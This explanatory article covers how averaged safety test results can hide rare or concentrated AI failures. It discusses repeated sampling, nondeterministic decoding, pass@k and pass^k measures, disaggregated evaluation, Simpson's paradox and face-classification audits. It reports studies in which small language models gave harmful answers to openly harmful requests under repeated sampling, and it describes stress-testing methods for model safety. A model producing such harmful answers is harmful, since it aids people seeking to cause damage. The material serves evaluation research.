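# Why Average Test Results Can Overstate the Safety of AI Systems

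## What does an average test result measure?

When developers test an AI system for safety, they usually report an average. For example, they might report that a chatbot gave harmful answers to 1% of a set of dangerous requests, or that a booking assistant broke its rules in 3 out of 100 runs. Buyers and regulators then read the figure as a measure of how safe the system is, but it can mislead them even when it is correct. Many AI systems give different answers to the same question, so a system that answered a question well in the test may answer it badly the next time. A few questions may also account for nearly all the bad answers. The average doesn't show either of these facts. What it measures depends on how these systems produce answers and how testers count the results.

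### Why a prompt has a probability of failure

A language model is a program that continues a text supplied by a user, called the prompt. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens produced so far. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt leads to the same answer. The software can instead sample, which means drawing the token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common, and a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

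A language model's outputs are stochastic, which means they are sampled from a probability distribution and the same input can give different results. Suppose that a user asks for a phishing email, and the model gives 98% probability to words that open a refusal and 2% to words that open a helpful reply. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so an answer that happens to open helpfully will tend to continue that way. The prompt therefore has a per-prompt failure probability, the chance that a single sampled answer is a failure while the model and its settings stay the same. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call this quantity "query-risk". Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, call it the latent failure probability, and treat each answer as the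 toss of a biased coin whose bias the tester can't observe directly.

Angell and colleagues measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording to get round the models' training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. The team then drew 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0, and 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The second figure counts a request that failed once in 10,000 tries the same as one that failed every time, so it is not a failure rate. It shows that for most of these requests the probability of failure was above zero, though often very small.

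The same reasoning applies to agents. An agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, read the results, and continue, often over many turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, points out that mistakes can propagate and compound. If each of 20 independent steps goes right 99% of the time, the whole run goes right only 82% of the time. Each task also has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another.

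### Judges and failure rates

To measure a failure rate, a tester needs a test set (a collection of prompts or tasks) and a judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure). The rate is the number of failures divided by the number of outputs on that test set. The choice of test set matters because a system that fails on 1% of requests for weapons is very different from one that fails on 1% of everyday questions.

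Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166, or 79%, rely wholly or mainly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. In the rest, a rude remark and a working recipe for poison can each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues recommend that testers call the result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because it describes how a system handled particular prompts and is by itself weak evidence of the chance of harm in use.

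The judge adds errors of its own. Angell and colleagues used a model that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted only scores of 0.75 or more as harmful, so an answer that scored 0.5 passed as safe. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with one author, who scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 80%. The reported percentages imply that the judge flagged 90 answers, 17 of them wrongly, and passed 23 that the author had marked as failures. These errors largely cancelled out, so the judge's total of 90 was close to the author's 96.

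Evaluators can't count on such luck when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred will give a system that never fails a failure rate of about 1%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends that evaluators check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

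### A mean of means

Suppose a tester puts M prompts to a system and draws N answers to each. Write Yᵢⱼ = 1 if answer j to prompt i is a failure, and 0 if it is not. The reported figure is then

average failure rate = (1/M) Σᵢ [ (1/N) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ ]

The inner mean averages over the answers to one prompt and estimates that prompt's failure probability. The outer mean then averages over the prompts, which is standard practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* explains that the institute's testing software, Inspect, by default averages the repeated scores for each prompt and then computes the overall metric from those averages. Testers can replace the inner mean with measures such as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) or that all k do (pass^k).

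The inner mean, taken over the answers to each prompt, doesn't show the individual answers, how serious each failure was, or how many answers were tested. No failures in 5 answers and no failures in 5,000 both come out as zero. The outer mean, taken over the prompts, doesn't show which prompts led to failures or how much the prompts differed. Ten prompts that each fail 10% of the time give the same result as one that always fails and nine that never do.

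Statistical methods can keep some of the information that an average discards. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variation in a set of scores into variation between questions, because some are harder than others, and variation between repeated answers to the same question. Two tests can have the same average but different splits. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example from ordinary reasoning tests in its *New Report* (February 2026). A group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on spotting invalid arguments. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions.

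### The hazard that Kroll and Berzins named

The worry about averages predates today's chatbots. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), Kroll and Berzins, computer scientists at the US Naval Postgraduate School, surveyed how AI can go wrong in military use. They listed "Probabilistic Behavior and Optimistic Performance Analysis" as one hazard.

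When ordinary software gives a wrong output, an engineer can find the fault and correct that case. Kroll and Berzins argue that a system that turns inputs into a distribution of outputs does not allow such "pointwise fixes", so its developers have to judge it in aggregate, by how often it is right. They accept that this has an advantage, because random noise in single cases cancels out and a system can do well overall even when some of its data are poor. But the aggregate weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in the test, so a system can fail completely on a rare kind and the average will hardly change. Errors on rare inputs are, in their phrase, "averaged away", which makes the system look better than it will prove in use.

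Kroll and Berzins give the example of a program that identifies aircraft parts and is given mostly parts from fixed-wing aircraft. If a test of 1,000 parts includes 980 from fixed-wing aircraft and 20 from helicopters, a program that gets all the fixed-wing parts right and all the helicopter parts wrong scores 98%. They also mention the search for periscopes in pictures of the sea. If 5 pictures in 10,000 contain a periscope, a program that never reports one is right 99.95% of the time but is useless for the search. As a remedy, they propose disaggregated evaluation, in which testers report results separately for each relevant group of cases. Testers need knowledge of the field to choose the groups, because the data do not come with the right ones marked. Separate results are especially important because pooled figures can reverse a comparison that holds within each group, an effect known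 as Simpson's paradox.

The claim about repair is a little too strong. A developer can block a particular prompt or filter out a particular answer, but a patch for one wording leaves similar wordings open. The developer cannot assume that the problem has gone, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can shift its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. The argument also overlooks rare outputs. Kroll and Berzins are concerned with rare inputs, but a sampling model can produce a rare output in response to a common input, and sorting the inputs into groups does not reveal that output. Training does not necessarily solve this problem either. Developers typically train for average-case performance, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this may fail to control rare events that do great harm.

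### Five ways to be misled

A good average can mislead for at least five reasons, and they call for different remedies.

- Testers may take too few repeats of each prompt to see failures that come up only now and then. A buyer who starts a used car once learns little about a starter motor that fails one morning in thirty.
- The failures may be concentrated in a few inputs, so that a low overall rate goes together with near-certain failure for some users. A restaurant can please 99% of its guests and make everyone with a nut allergy ill.
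- The test may be too small to include a rare failure at all, in which case a clean result still leaves room for a failure rate that matters (an upper confidence bound says how much room). Someone who opens one box of eggs and finds none broken knows little about the rest of the lorry.
- Developers may run several tests, or score one test in several ways, and publish the most favourable result. A student who sits five mock exams and mentions only the best is telling the truth about that exam.
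- The conditions of use may differ from those of the test. A learner who has driven only on dry, empty roads has yet to show how she copes with snow.

The last of these is the hardest to fix with better arithmetic. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testing under conditions as close to those of actual use as is practical. Researchers at Princeton ran more than 500 tests on 14 leading models. They wrote to NIST that their findings, which they call preliminary, are consistent with a growing number of field reports of a gap between agents' test scores and their performance in deployment.

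Of these reasons, testing each prompt too few times is the easiest to misunderstand. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that tests with three or fewer samples per prompt systematically underestimate the risk of failure. Such tests do underestimate the number of prompts that can fail and the chance that a repeated prompt will fail at least once, but even one sample per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate.

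### Two systems with the same average

Two systems each fail 1% of single-sample tests. System A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while System B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. If a prompt has failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For each prompt in System A, the chance of at least one failure in 100 samples is therefore 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

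| Samples per prompt | Prompts with at least one failure, System A | Prompts with at least one failure, System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

Both systems have an average failure rate of 1% in every row. Wang's split distinguishes them because all the variation in System A is between repeated answers to the same prompt, while all the variation in System B is between prompts. A tester can see this difference only by sampling at least some prompts more than once.

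For a user who sends 100 different prompts picked at random, the two systems are equally risky, with a 63% chance of at least one failure. The risks differ when a user repeats a prompt. A user who gets a bad answer from System A can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, but if the prompt is among the 1% that System B fails, asking again will never help. System B is easier for the developer to fix, because one pass through the test set finds every prompt in it that fails. The same pass with System A finds an arbitrary 1% of the prompts, and 99% of those will pass a second test even if the developer changes nothing, which is the same result a successful repair would produce.

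Real models fall between the two. Broadwater and Broadwater tested Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, on 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety test set. They took five samples per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The failure rate was 0.63% both times, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to 290. If every prompt had failed at the 0.63% rate, the longer run would have produced failures on about 3,500 prompts, so the failures are concentrated in a small part of the test set, much as in System B. But those 290 prompts failed only about one time in eight on average, which is why five samples missed most of them. Of the 84 prompts that failed in the shorter run, eight never failed in the longer one.

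## How much do results change when the same test is run again?

A tester who runs the same safety test twice often gets two different sets of failures, even when the overall failure rate barely changes. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software samples its answers. Some remains even with sampling turned off, and the users and tools that agents deal with add more. How much this variation matters depends on whether one success in several attempts is enough or every attempt has to succeed.

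### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

Sampling is the deliberate source of variation between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0, combined with nucleus sampling, as typical of chat products. In nucleus sampling, the software draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 90%. In the earlier example of the phishing email, where a harmful opening had a probability of 2%, nucleus sampling would usually remove that opening, while a higher temperature without nucleus sampling would make it more common. A failure rate therefore applies to a model at particular settings, and a tester who uses different settings from the product's is not measuring the product's failure rate.

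The same prompt can produce different answers even when the temperature is set to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding and should remove chance. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics chip splits long sums among many parallel processes, and the order in which it combines the partial sums can vary.

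The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model continuing a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A small rounding difference can reverse the order, and the two answers may have little in common from that point on.

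A user can't control how the server rounds its sums, because that depends partly on what other people are doing. To save time, a server handles many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Even if each routine is repeatable for a given batch, a different batch size can lead the software to divide up its sums differently, and so to round differently. Joshi and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified changing batch sizes in 2025 as a primary reason most language-model services look nondeterministic to their users.

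Thinking Machines Lab treats the variation as a bug. It has shown that routines that add numbers in a fixed order, whatever the batch size, can give identical outputs every time, though they tend to run more slowly. These routines don't help if the provider replaces the model without changing its name. Atil and colleagues, cited by Joshi and colleagues, repeated the same tests at temperature zero and saw accuracy on some tasks fluctuate by double-digit percentages. Final answers, such as the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, were often much more stable than the wording around them.

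### What a single deterministic run can miss

Testers often use greedy decoding because it makes a test easier to repeat. Joshi and colleagues argue that it also hides rare failures. Suppose that a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 40% of the time, and with each of two helpful openings 30% of the time. Greedy decoding picks the refusal because it is the most likely opening, and the test records no failure. But a user whose software samples the model's replies will get a harmful one 60% of the time. The test would also record no failure if the true rate were one in a million.

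The gap between a greedy test's result and what users see widens as users draw more answers. If a prompt's greedy answer is safe but each sampled answer has a 1% chance of failing, a greedy test counts the prompt as safe however often it is run. A user who draws 16 answers, though, has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The argument is right about such prompts, but it combines two effects. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can move the average failure rate in either direction. If a harmful opening has a probability of 60%, greedy decoding always fails, which makes the system look worse than it is for a user who samples. Drawing 16 answers instead of one can only raise the chance of seeing a failure. Joshi and colleagues compare one greedy answer with several sampled ones, so part of their gap would appear even if the greedy test had measured the single-answer failure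 rate perfectly. A tester can separate the two effects by also reporting the average failure rate for one sampled answer. Joshi and colleagues' comparison of seven models doesn't establish the size of either effect, because its caption refers to simulations.

A deterministic test suits a product that uses greedy decoding on software with fully repeatable arithmetic. It then measures what users will get, at least for the exact wording of the test. But Joshi and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds a prompt that works on such a product can rely on it to work every time. For products that sample, they propose aiming for a stable distribution of answers instead. Two testers should then find the same failure rate, within sampling error, even if none of their individual answers match.

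### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues found a large gap between the results from one greedy answer and those from 10,000 sampled answers for all five of their models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully with greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
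| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% means that one request out of 313 produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 samples, 56 had. The greedy test was also a poor way to compare some of the models. It gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same score, five requests each. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more. That pattern would arise if Llama had very small failure probabilities on many requests, while Qwen had larger ones on fewer. Which model is safer then depends on how often people repeat a request. The relevant measure for someone who asks only once is the average failure probability, which the table doesn't include.

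Counting requests with at least one harmful answer magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never produced a harmful answer would still have about 63% of its requests flagged at least once. Errors at that rate can't explain the whole result, because the judge flagged none of the roughly 2.6 million answers Olmo gave to the other 257 requests. But the judge may have made more mistakes on other models' answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

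The percentages also don't carry over to leading commercial systems. The five models are small and open, they answer without a separate reasoning stage, and each conversation had only one turn. The requests were openly harmful, unlike most users' requests. But for commercial systems too, one safe answer gives little information about the size of a small failure probability. Estimating that probability by brute force takes a lot of computation, and Angell and colleagues developed a method based on importance sampling that takes less.

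Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tests models by sending the same prompt many times and raising the sampling temperature. The idea comes from electronics, where engineers apply heat, voltage or vibration to a component so that its weaknesses show up sooner. Broadwater tested several models on about 90 prompts from the AIRBench safety set, five from each of 18 categories. The shallow test drew three answers per prompt at temperature zero, to approximate ordinary practice. The deep test sampled the same prompts repeatedly at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on the shallow test could have substantially different failure rates on the deep one.

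Too few repeats per prompt can't be the whole explanation. The shallow test yields only about 270 answers, and the three answers to each prompt will often be nearly identical at temperature zero, so the test is little more informative than one with 90 answers. Even if all 270 answers were independent, models with failure rates of 0.5% and 1.5% would produce about one and four failures, a difference that chance could easily hide. The deep test's higher temperatures also change the failure rates themselves. Broadwater counts as a failure every answer that the judge doesn't label safe and coherent, so the figures include gibberish as well as harmful answers. Broadwater also cautions that repeated answers may not be fully independent, in which case the usual error margins are too narrow. Models of overdispersion address this problem.

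### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

For agents, researchers usually count successes. They describe repeated attempts by the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) or of k successes in a row (pass^k). If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several versions of a program, run them all and keep one that works. Pass^k matters more for an agent that issues refunds, because a customer who gets the wrong amount isn't helped if another customer gets the right one. The table of harmful requests above shows a form of pass@k in which k is 10,000 and a harmful answer counts as a success.

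A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded. The standard method looks at every possible choice of k runs from the n. It then calculates the share of choices with at least one success, for pass@k, or with nothing but successes, for pass^k. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

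estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has an estimated pass^8 (the chance that eight runs all succeed) of 1/45, or 2.2%. This is because there are 45 ways to choose 8 of the 10 runs, and only one includes only successes. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power instead gives 16.8%, more than seven times as much.

The figure of 16.8% would be correct if the agent's true success probability were exactly 0.8, but ten runs can't establish that. An agent with a true probability of 0.8 will sometimes succeed nine or ten times out of ten, and raising 0.9 or 1.0 to the eighth power gives 43% or 100%. If a tester repeated the ten-run test many times, these high results would pull the average estimate up to about 29%, so raising the observed success rate to the eighth power overestimates pass^8 on average. The counting method gives 100% after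 ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven or fewer. Over many repeats these results average exactly 16.8%, so the method is unbiased, but any single result is very rough. Ten runs are too few to measure pass^8 well by either method.

The contrast between Systems A and B applies to agents too. Suppose agent X succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while agent Y always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others. Given eight attempts at a task, agent X is almost certain to succeed at least once (pass@8), but it has only a 16.8% chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8). For agent Y, both figures are 80%. A company could let agent Y handle the tasks it is known to solve and give the rest to staff. It couldn't do this with agent X, which may fail at any task. Agent X would be the better choice if someone could easily check each attempt and have the agent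 retry after a failure.

### Repeated runs of current agents

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times. The tasks, from a test called Thinkingbox, cover retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user, consults records and changes them. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and the run fails if a required change is missing or the agent has made an extra one. For 30 of the tasks, a judge also checks the agent's final message.

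Kimi-K3, a large open-weight model, passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs (pass@20), but its reported rate for passing all 20 (pass^20) was 17.60%. The share of tasks it actually passed in every run was lower still, at 13.4% (68 of 507). The reported figure is higher because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives some credit to tasks with a few failures. They preferred this to a strict count, which gives zero for any task with even one failure and so barely distinguishes the weaker models. The published pass^20 for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, matches its strict count, so the published figures may not all come from one formula. The last column below therefore uses the strict count for every model.

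| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra is much more like agent Y. Astra solved 231 tasks every time, never solved 147, and had mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 solved 68 every time, never solved 31, and had mixed results on the other 408. A buyer who saw only the averages would have no reason to expect this difference.

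Some of this variation comes from the simulated user, which is also a language model that samples its replies, so a task can lead to a slightly different conversation each time. In a sample of its follow-up messages, automated judges flagged 6.3% as containing unsupported claims or contradictions, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Li and colleagues also count technical errors, such as a failed call to a model's server, as failed runs. Counting them this way hardly changes an average, but it can change the last column much more. If 1% of runs failed for technical reasons, an otherwise perfect agent would complete all 20 runs on only 82% of the tasks.

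Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how such results have changed over time. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test. They excluded another 24 airline tasks that had known errors.

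To measure consistency, they take the share p̂ of a task's runs that succeeded, calculate (2p̂ − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. Agent Y would score 1 and agent X 0.36. But with only five runs per task, the measure makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and agent X would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

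Even so, consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. The formula may also contribute, because a model that always fails gets full marks for consistency. The team's overall reliability score combines consistency with how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results and how well the agent copes with rewording, tool failures and changes to its tools. This score improved less than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The comparison needs care, since a point of accuracy and a point on a composite score are different quantities. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other researchers might reasonably choose different components for the score.

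Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any remaining variation would have causes other than sampling. Reasoning models, which produce long intermediate text before they answer, don't let users set a temperature, so these models ran at their providers' default settings. Ordinary sampling may therefore account for some of their inconsistency. For the other models, Rabanser and colleagues note that the zero temperature probably makes the results look better than a user would find at a higher temperature.

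### Will greater capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that making a model more capable would solve this problem if it reached perfect accuracy, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests. At any lower accuracy, two models with the same score can differ in a way that matters to users. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so its developer can identify those tasks and exclude them from the model's use, while the other fails on a different set each time.

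A high enough average success rate guarantees that a model will be reliable across repeated runs, but most agents' averages are too low to guarantee much. For a given average a, pass^k (the average chance that a model succeeds on all k runs of a task) is lowest, at aᵏ, when every task has the same success probability. It is highest, at a, when each task either always succeeds or always fails. With an average of 60%, pass^20 can be anywhere from 0.004% to 60%. With an average of 99%, it must be between 82% and 99%, and with 99.9%, between 98% and 99.9%.

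The Thinkingbox results include models newer than any that Rabanser and colleagues tested, and they suggest that repeatability can improve quickly. Of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 25% in all 20 runs. For Claude Opus 5, that share was 60%, and the average success rate also rose, from 32.1% to 66.5%. OpenAI's models fit this pattern less well. Their share went from 28% for GPT-5.4 to 19% for GPT-5.6-sol and then to 64% for GPT-6 Astra, while their average success rates fell from 65.4% to 61.9% and then to 58.3%. The most repeatable of the three had the lowest average, so repeatability doesn't simply follow from success on the task. One test can't show what caused the changes in repeatability.

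### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, also reflect both capability and reliability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The 50% horizon is longer and more prominent. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to depend on the agent, although failing one task in five would still be too often for most unsupervised work.

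The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model that links the two. It assumes a constant hazard, which means that the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes again measured in human working time. If λ is the hazard and t the length of the task, then

probability of success = e^(−λt)

The length at which success falls to 80%, called the 80% horizon, is −ln(0.8)/λ, where λ is the hazard. The 50% horizon is −ln(0.5)/λ. Dividing the first by the second cancels λ, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every model. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes.

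Measuring both horizons can test the assumption of a constant hazard. One reason to expect a ratio below 0.32 is that tasks that take a person equally long are not equally hard for an agent. If half of the tasks have nine times the hazard of the other half, the ratio falls to 0.25, because the hard tasks start to fail while they are still short and the easy ones keep the success rate up at greater lengths. Any mixture of different constant hazards lowers the ratio. A ratio above 0.32 would suggest that the hazard grows as a task goes on, perhaps because small errors build up.

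An 80% horizon also doesn't distinguish agent X from agent Y. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks may have an 80% chance of completing each one, or it may always complete the same 80% and always fail the rest. The horizon is the same in both cases, so a tester has to run each task repeatedly to find out which kind of agent it is.

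## How can a good average hide serious failures, and which figures reveal them?

Running each task repeatedly shows which tasks a system fails on, but not whether those tasks all come from the same kind of user or how much harm the failures do. To find out, a tester has to break the average down by type of case and measure the harm from each failure.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a health chatbot gets two kinds of question. General questions make up 98% of the test, and the chatbot answers 0.1% of them harmfully. Questions about medicine doses for children make up the other 2%, and it answers 20% of those harmfully. Its average failure rate is

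0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.498%

or about 0.5%. In a test of 1,000 questions, the developer would expect about five failures, four of them among the 20 questions about doses.

A children's hospital then adopts the chatbot, and dose questions rise to 10% of the total. The overall failure rate becomes 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 20%, or about 2.1%. This is roughly four times the earlier 0.5%, even though the chatbot answers each kind of question as well as before. A tester can work out the average for any mix of questions from the two separate rates, but not from the 0.5% alone.

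Kroll and Berzins describe a military example of this problem. Engineers test a targeting system on land in a temperate climate, where dust clouds are rare, and the navy then uses it near deserts, where they are common. For safety tests of language models, Yu and colleagues recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs in use. Their calculations suggest that two systems with similar test scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose.

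### Simpson's paradox and individual risk

If the developer releases a new version of the chatbot and tests it on a different mix of questions, the worse version can also get the better average.

| Version | Failures on general questions | Failures on dose questions | Failures on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 of 500 (1%) | 80 of 500 (16%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |
| New | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

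The new version is worse on both kinds of question, but its overall failure rate is less than half the old one's. This is Simpson's paradox. It arises here because the new version was given a much easier test. On the old version's mix of questions, the new one would have failed 11% of the time. Kroll and Berzins cite a well-known case from graduate admissions at a large university, where there appeared to be a bias against women in the overall figures but not in the departments' own figures. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

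The paradox can't occur if both versions answer the same questions in the same proportions. It is a danger when each company chooses its own test, or when a buyer compares complaint rates for two products with different users.

A related mistake, called ecological inference, is to assume that a group's average risk applies to each person in it. The chatbot's average failure rate is 0.5%, but no user in the example faces that risk on any question. A parent asking about a dose faces a 20% risk, forty times the average, while someone asking a general question faces a 0.1% risk. Even the 20% may not apply to a particular parent, because the chatbot may always fail on doses of one medicine and never on the others.

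### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru showed how much an average could hide in commercial products. In 2017, they tested three programs that label a face as male or female. They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for a good balance of men and women and of darker and lighter skin. The table gives each program's error rates.

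| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Separate results for sex and for skin type would have shown only part of the problem. IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

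The overall error rates would probably have been lower on IJB-A, an existing NIST test set of 500 public figures, of whom only 4.4% were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With the same error rate for each group, IBM's program would have had an overall error rate of 5.1% on that mix instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's would have had 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

To check whether poorer photographs from some parliaments could explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were consistent in pose and lighting and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's program was wrong about 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no errors on the others in this group. Buolamwini and Gebru also warned that skin colour itself might not be the cause, because it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were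 rare in the programs' training data.

These error rates are out of date, because all three companies released new versions within seven months. When auditors repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. The gap between the groups with the lowest and highest error rates had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The auditors also tested Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered. Its overall error rate of 8.7% was lower than those of Face++ and IBM in 2017, but the program was wrong about 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

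Later tests by NIST covered face recognition, the separate task of deciding whose face a photograph shows. NIST (2019) found that demographic differences varied by algorithm. In searches of one photograph against many, the most equitable algorithms also ranked among the most accurate, so fairness to each group did not require lower average accuracy. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with a summary table last updated in March 2025, shows how error rates vary by age, sex and race. For age estimation, another separate task, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that both demographic gaps and average errors were falling among the newest algorithms.

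### Failures in unexpected places

A tester could have thought to check sex and skin colour in advance, but Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found failures concentrated where few testers would have thought to look. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates with blanks for the names, objects and numbers, and made about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each problem several times, and each model's most common answer counted as its final one. In three combinations of model and template, a single value in one blank accounted for more than 80% of the failures.

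- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had to work out the amount of sugar in a coffee recipe from a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water. When the ratio specified one cup of water, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. That value accounted for 86% of its failures.
- The model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, had to count a juggler's blue golf balls. In 82% of its failures, the blue balls were 2/7 of the golf balls, and the model got the multiplication wrong.
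- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43 in a problem about areas of fruit. An area of 35 accounted for 81% of its failures.

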